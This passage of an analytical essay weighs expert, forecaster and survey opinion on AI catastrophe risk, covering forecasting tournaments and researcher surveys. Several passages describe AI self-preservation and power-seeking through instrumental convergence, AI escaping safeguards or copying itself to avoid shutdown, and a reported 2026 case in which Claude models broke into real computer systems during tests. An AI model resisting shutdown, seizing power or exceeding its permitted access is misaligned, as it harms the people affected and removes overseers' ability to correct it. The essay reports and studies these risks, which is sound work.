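5. **Does the field have a record of being right?** Chemists can make substances that work as promised. Where a field has no such record, as must be true of any field that predicts an unprecedented event such as an AI catastrophe, outsiders lose less by not belonging to it. But they do not gain a record of their own because the specialists lack one.

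*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, also by Levy, raises a serious objection to any such list. It argues that lay people who use criteria to choose between experts are themselves doing something close to trespassing. For example, a lay person may trust one expert over another because the second has a financial interest, without being able to judge whose interests are more compromising.

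The medical figures help a little with that example because they replace a guess about financial interests with a measured average. The objection is harder to answer for the fourth question, since a newcomer may not know which replies are best. Readers should therefore use the answers only as a rough guide to which opinions deserve more weight. If they cannot answer a question, they should not count it for or against the speaker.

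A rough estimate of an outsider's reliability is often enough. Someone whose typical error is twice as large as another person's gets a quarter of the weight. Suppose a well-placed expert puts a risk at 10% and an outsider who does badly on several of the questions puts it at 40%. If their typical errors are equal, the weighted average is 25%. If the outsider's is twice as large, the average is 16%, and if it is four times as large, the average is about 12%. Judging whether the outsider is less reliable therefore affects the result more than judging whether their error is two or four times as large.

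## Who has the knowledge that AI risk questions call for

How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is a hybrid question in Ballantyne's sense, because no single field has all the evidence. It contains at least five smaller questions:

| Part of the question | Fields with relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become, and when? | Machine learning (the method behind today's AI), computer hardware, economics |
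| Will they pursue aims that their developers did not intend? | Machine learning, AI safety research, parts of philosophy and psychology |
| Will safeguards fail to stop them? | Computer security, safety engineering, machine learning |
| Will companies and governments fail to respond in time? | Political science, economics, law, history |
| Will society be unable to withstand the damage? | Public health, military studies, emergency planning |

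People could also cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI to build weapons. The second part would then be about human aims, which experts on terrorism would know more about than computer scientists.

The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that all five parts go badly. Multiplying invented figures of 90%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 30% gives about 2%. Each figure has to assume that the earlier parts have already gone badly. If AI systems have just escaped their safeguards, for example, governments have probably been regulating them poorly, so a failure to respond is more likely than usual. Someone who forgets this will underestimate the risk.

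People who disagree about AI risk do disagree about these parts. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and argument. The resulting study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people at everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society will respond. Knowledge of machine learning helps with the first two but much less with the others.

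A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that people are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on parts of a question within their field and by a factor of 3 on parts outside it. These factors only make sense for probabilities well below 100%. If the errors are independent, we can find the typical error on the whole question by taking the natural logarithm of the factor for each part, squaring the logarithms, adding the squares, taking the square root of the sum and exponentiating the result.

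| Who answers | Typical error on the whole question |
|---|---|
| Political scientist, expert on one part | Factor of 9.3 |
| Machine-learning researcher, expert on three parts | Factor of 5.5 |
| The same researcher with perfect knowledge of those three parts | Factor of 4.7 |
| Team with an expert on every part | Factor of 2.5 |

Even if the researcher knew everything about machine learning, their answer would still typically be off by a factor of nearly 5. Anyone who answers the whole question alone is therefore going beyond their expertise on some of it. Machine-learning researchers do this less than most people, which is a reason to give their answers more weight than a political scientist's, but not to treat them as conclusive.

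### What AI experts know about safety research

Even on the second part of the question, many AI experts have not read the relevant research. Field asked the 111 experts in his survey how well they knew several terms from safety research and machine learning.

| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
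| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
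| Markov random fields | A way to model variables that influence their neighbours | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the most important of these for judging the risk. An AI system can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on, has more resources and prevents people from changing its goal. So a system whose only goal is to prove theorems would have a reason to resist being shut down, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In the survey, 70% of the academics had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

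Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning, especially difficult topics such as Markov random fields. Knowing less about Markov random fields may not matter much, because they play little part in today's chatbots. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it.

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (only about four people) agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

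Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. If so, some AI experts are calm because they have never come across the argument for worrying. But the correlation could equally arise because worried people read about the danger, while those who think it far-fetched have no reason to learn its vocabulary.

Field's experiment gives some evidence on which is right. He randomly assigned participants to read a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, whichever they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger one. The sceptics in its 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on it and could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end. Their median estimate of the probability of an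 existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, partly because policymakers had started to pay attention to the risk.

Ignorance was not the main reason for these sceptics' low estimates. Most of them were superforecasters (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) rather than machine-learning researchers, so the result may not fully apply to Field's experts.

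Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of Field's experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A reader should ask whether an expert has considered that possibility, whatever they call it. An expert who dismisses it without considering it is judging a field they do not know. However, knowing the vocabulary does not show that a safety researcher's estimate is right.

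### The 2022 tournament

A record of correct predictions is a better test of expertise than vocabulary. The largest attempt to compare such records on threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. They forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other.

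The organisers could not reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, since no one would be alive to be paid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they instead tested bonus payments for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Forecasters who were better at predicting the others gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, but that shows only that they understood what other people think.

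For extinction caused by AI before 2100, the median estimates were:

- 0.38% among superforecasters
- 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks
- 3% among AI experts

The gap was similar for a less extreme outcome, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for an AI catastrophe of that kind were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

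Something that the AI experts share with the specialists in nuclear and biological risks, rather than an understanding of AI, must explain most of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The AI experts put the risk at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The nuclear and biological specialists had no training in AI, yet they put it at 2%. Measured in log odds, the gap between them and the superforecasters is about four fifths as large as the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

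The disagreement may partly reflect general outlook, since participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Social circles may also play a part. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats such threats as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Specialists also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. None of this shows which group was right.

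Estimating very small probabilities is a separate skill, and expertise in AI doesn't provide it. When the institute asked the public for the odds of extinction and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median answer was roughly a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. The wording probably affects superforecasters and specialists less than the public, but nobody knows how much less.

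Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their accuracy won't be tested soon. That is plausible, but we would also expect this pattern if the believers are right. A theory that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people predicts nothing unusual before then.

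### Who predicted the pace of AI

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups among them differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

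Yet the individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other did.

On AI, both groups expected progress to be too slow. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

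| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

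The AI experts gave these outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But AI models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise probably explains all four outcomes, so the strength of the evidence is closer to 2.5 to 1.

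AI specialists expected faster progress in AI than superforecasters did and were less wrong, but their better result may reflect enthusiasm for their own subject as much as knowledge of it. Climate specialists also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, and they were more wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

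More recent forecasts cover the pace of AI progress in more detail. The research group Epoch AI helped score a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
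| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These worried forecasters predicted AI's test scores well but were worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

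*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider range of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically happened in six to 18 months. The result favors Todd's own 2025 argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds that most of his errors underestimated progress. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

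The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a great unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to one of the seven, with a computer-checked proof. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, an enthusiast, of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would do this in 2025. He was wrong by about nine months, and the researchers' median by nearly 28 years.

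Sceptics have had successes too. The same list marks Gary Marcus as correct in predicting that no single system would complete more than four of a set of demanding tasks by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write, Elon Musk on AI surpassing any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its count does not measure how reliable company leaders are in general. It also counts a prediction that came true a few months late as a miss.

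Company leaders are well placed to predict the near future, since they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. Another of their forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined this forecast sceptically. The other groups have been revising their views. In spring 2026, a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

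### What a forecast of speed says about danger

How accurately someone has predicted the pace of AI is evidence about the first of the five parts. If someone gave catastrophe a low probability because they thought powerful AI was far away, and AI then advanced faster than they expected, their estimate should rise.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at 3%. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate was more than four times as high, which would be about 1.5%. So by the superforecasters' own reasoning, much of the gap came from their expecting slower progress, though the experts' estimate might also rise on the same assumption.

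The speed of AI progress explains less of the disagreement in the 2023 study. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work before 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final estimate by its median gives the chance of a catastrophe once such AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Dividing medians is only approximate, but it shows that nearly all of this gap comes from the later parts of the question.

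Part of the dispute is about how soon AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Test scores do not show how long a very capable AI would take to gain power over people, or whether anyone would stop it.

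The participants looked hard for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would settle the matter. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Both groups also said they would be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds, so their estimates are not fully independent.

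The follow-up to the 2022 tournament compared each person's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So accuracy on those questions is no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones, although there were only 38 questions and most had nothing to do with catastrophes.

AI may soon make better forecasts than any of these people, but the same difficulty would remain for a question as unusual as human extinction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

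We should therefore give more weight to forecasters who have predicted the speed of AI progress well when the question is when powerful AI will arrive, but little extra weight when it is whether AI will have harmful aims or how governments will react. Company leaders have been the most accurate about speed, which is no reason to accept their views on safety.

### Three famous statements

The five questions for judging an outsider are useful even when the speaker is famous and the claim is vague. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held people back.

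Hawking had no training in machine learning and no record of forecasting technology, and skill in black hole physics does not obviously transfer to either. But he had done one of the things Ballantyne recommends when, earlier that year, he wrote an article on the subject for the Independent with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and two other physicists. He also claimed only that a disaster was possible, which takes much less evidence to support than a probability does.

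Part of Hawking's reasoning looks better now than it did in 2014. AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, though people still direct it. Specialists who once seemed relaxed have also come to agree with him. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hawking's central claim remains untested, since he gave no date or probability. A reader who already knows Russell's view should give Hawking's very little extra weight, because much of it probably came from the same source.

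The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed such warnings in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that no law of complex systems requires intelligent agents to "turn into ruthless conquistadors". He argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power, which humans have because of how they evolved. He also expected engineers to develop AI gradually and test it for safety, as they do with other technology.

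Pinker was closer to the subject than Hawking. As an expert on language and the mind, he has relevant knowledge about how intelligence and motives differ. But whether training gives an AI system unintended aims is a question about machine learning, and his book did not deal well with the strongest reply, the theory of instrumental convergence. According to this theory, power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI could seek it without wanting it for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both published versions of the theory years earlier. Pinker did discuss AI that pursues a badly chosen goal, and replied that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. But a system can understand a wish without adopting it. Pinker also quoted Russell to support the idea that safety is a normal part of engineering, although Russell considers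 the danger serious.

Events have supported Pinker on some points. Today's models are good at working out what their users mean, and no AI has tried to conquer anyone. But in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were part of the safety process Pinker trusted. Anthropic partly blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which requires no thirst for power. Pinker's argument deserves some weight against stories of AI that hates or envies people, but little against the case that safety researchers make.

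Leading AI scientists can also make claims outside their expertise. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years. He knew as much as anyone about how neural networks recognise images. But how many radiologists a country needs also depends on how many scans doctors order, what else radiologists do, who is liable for mistakes and what regulators allow. Hinton had no record of answering these questions, which belong to economists, lawyers and doctors.

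AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as a miss. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Following Hinton's advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse, even though he was right that AI would become good at reading scans. His 10–20% estimate of the risk from AI also depends on both technical and social judgements. He is an authority on what neural networks may learn to do, but how governments and the public will respond is as far outside his field as the demand for radiologists was.

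## What surveys of AI risk opinion asked, and of whom

To learn what a typical AI scientist thinks about AI risk, researchers can ask a whole group the same question instead of relying on the estimate of someone famous, such as Geoffrey Hinton. Published results include 3%, 5%, 25% and 70%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked, whom they asked and who replied.

### Asking for a probability

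In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed a survey invitation to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) in 2022. About 18,500 of the emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking the survey, which typically took 16 minutes.

They asked half of the respondents what probability they put on "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment, as defined earlier. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can pull a mean far above the median. For example, if ten people answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 64%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the two highest answers would make up 70% of the total.

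The figures used here are from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Katja Grace led another wave of the survey in 2024, which she mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her replies to the survey's critics. The results are probably those in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Asking for the biggest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues think asking researchers for predictions hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they e-mailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large public archive, and offered no payment. They published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025 and a paper a year later.

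The reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, about 4% of the people invited. Of the 3,718 who answered the open question, 3.4% named something the team classed as existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, but it is consistent with the 5% from the earlier survey. The 5% is a probability of extinction, and the 3% is the share of people who rank extinction as their top worry. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation because it is already happening, the median probability is 5% and only 3% of the researchers name extinction first.

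Researchers in the two surveys seem to rank the dangers similarly. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern.

Researchers in both surveys were also mostly positive about AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. A researcher who says AI will probably be good for humanity may therefore still think there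 is a non-negligible risk of disaster.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could go into up to three categories, and some of these people may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. However one groups the answers, most researchers worried more about something else.

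### Safety leaders, forecasters and the public

People who work on preventing catastrophes give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

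The question did not mention AI, so the 25% should include nuclear war and pandemics, although most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind. They disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Few people would attend such a meeting unless they already thought the danger was large, so the survey is good evidence of what the field's leaders believe, but not of what an average expert would conclude after studying the subject.

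The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They did this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

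| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who accepts the figures for 2100, considers only these two scenarios and thinks them equally likely should put the overall risk at 6%. An expert who accepts the same figures but is 90% sure of rapid progress should put it at 9.2%. The two would disagree only about how fast AI will progress, though their answers would seem to show that they disagree about how dangerous it is.

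Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of the survey by Grace and colleagues, the year by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. This is a reason to doubt that AI researchers reason like the panel's experts. If they do, their 2023 answers are out of date, because AI has progressed faster than most of them expected.

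The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore don't rate every AI risk lower than experts do, although they gave much lower estimates of extinction in the 2022 tournament. They may doubt that a disaster would grow large enough to end humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of these results does not divide the experts by employer, so readers cannot tell from it whether company staff answered differently from academics.

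For its 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public, the Pew Research Center asked about AI's effects on society, not about extinction. 56% of the experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that both groups nevertheless wanted more regulation.

The surveys are hard to compare directly, since hardly any two share both a question and a population:

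| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six AI venues (15% of those contacted) | Probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (about 4% of those invited) | Biggest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
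| Pew Research Center | 2024 | 1,013 AI experts, and US adults | Effect of AI on the US over 20 years | Positive: 56% of experts, 17% of public |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in preventing catastrophes | Probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book talk | Probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 50% before the talk, 70% after |
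| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | Probability that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### How the wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. They also asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

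| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should not get higher answers than the first. The mean answer to the second question was 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

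The last question had the lowest mean, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist, both of which should raise the answers. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to consider the good ones, which they can forget when asked only about extinction. Means of 9% and 16.2% differ by a factor of about two in the odds. Nobody knows which format better measures what people believe, so any correction of these averages starts from a figure that is uncertain by about that factor.

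AI Impacts emphasises that the medians vary less than the means. But Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a different median with a nearly identical question. In 2019 they asked AI researchers to divide 100% among the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

The way a question was asked had even larger effects on answers about dates. Researchers in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. For the question about tasks, the even-chance date was 17 years away among researchers asked to name the year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those asked to give the probability for a given year.

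The public's answers can change far more, as the nearly million-fold drop described earlier shows. That version of the question included unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, at 1 in 300,000. A million-fold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

Grace doubts that researchers who answered 5% had a real estimate as small as 0.0001%, because someone with that estimate would round it to 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 10%, which are even harder to explain as clumsy ways of writing "almost never". People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other small probabilities while doing so, gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

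These are good reasons to believe that most researchers meant a probability of several per cent, but they do not show that the researchers were right.

### Who did not reply

In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people contacted did not reply. If their opinions differed from those of the people who replied, non-response bias skewed the results.

On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Given the response rate, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents would have done the same, to 94%, if all of them would have. The overall share would fall below half, and the median below 5%, if the share among non-respondents were under 49%. That is only about nine points lower than among respondents, so a small difference between the two groups could make it false that most AI researchers see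 at least a 5% risk. It would take a much larger difference to bring the median close to zero.

Grace gives several reasons to think the difference is small. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have accepted or declined because of it. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and most of them probably left before they reached any mention of extinction. Even if all 492 would have answered below 5%, the share at or above 5% would fall only from 58% to about 49%.

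Her best evidence is on whether enthusiasts skewed the results. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so worried people rushing to take part cannot explain that figure. But people who find the subject silly may have refused to take part.

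Some people did refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to say why they had declined, and two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to measure how common this is.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median probability of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so a more representative sample might give slightly higher answers.

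Highly cited researchers were also less likely to respond, at 69% of the average rate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey would attract junior people. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Still, 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. More replies from veterans might therefore lower the overall figure a little.

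O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger problem with non-response. They received finished surveys for 5% of the e-mails they sent, compared with 13% for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts also criticises them for reporting no attempt to reduce or measure the resulting bias. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly. Their 3% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

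### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many reflected the perspective of people who expect doom. For some, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers accept. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion.

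He is right that an answer based on an assumption is not a forecast. If someone thinks such machines have a 60% chance of ever existing and would then carry a 10% risk of extinction, the risk from them is 6%, and quoting the 10% without the assumption would overstate it. The distinction matters to many researchers, as O'Donovan and colleagues found that 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. But the assumption cannot explain the 16.2%, because the three questions specifically about extinction don't contain it and produced higher averages than the question that does.

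Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would prefer to fund research that does. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. These criticisms are harder to answer, because a typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey and nobody had to justify a number. Respondents gave higher answers to the version about losing control, which shows how much a hint about the mechanism can affect answers.

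O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and reveals very little about their diversity or uncertainty. The first objection is fair, since researchers have been poor at predicting even the speed of progress in their own field. The second is less convincing, because the probabilities in the 2023 survey varied enormously, and 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. An open question about researchers' biggest worry reveals more kinds of concern, but it cannot distinguish a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from one who puts it at zero if both worry most about jobs.

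Grace gives two reasons for using probabilities. First, even rough answers can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Second, policymakers have to act on some guess about the risk, and she thinks many well-informed people often guess better than one official. The first argument is stronger because it depends only on researchers reporting their opinions honestly, while the second also depends on those opinions being informative.

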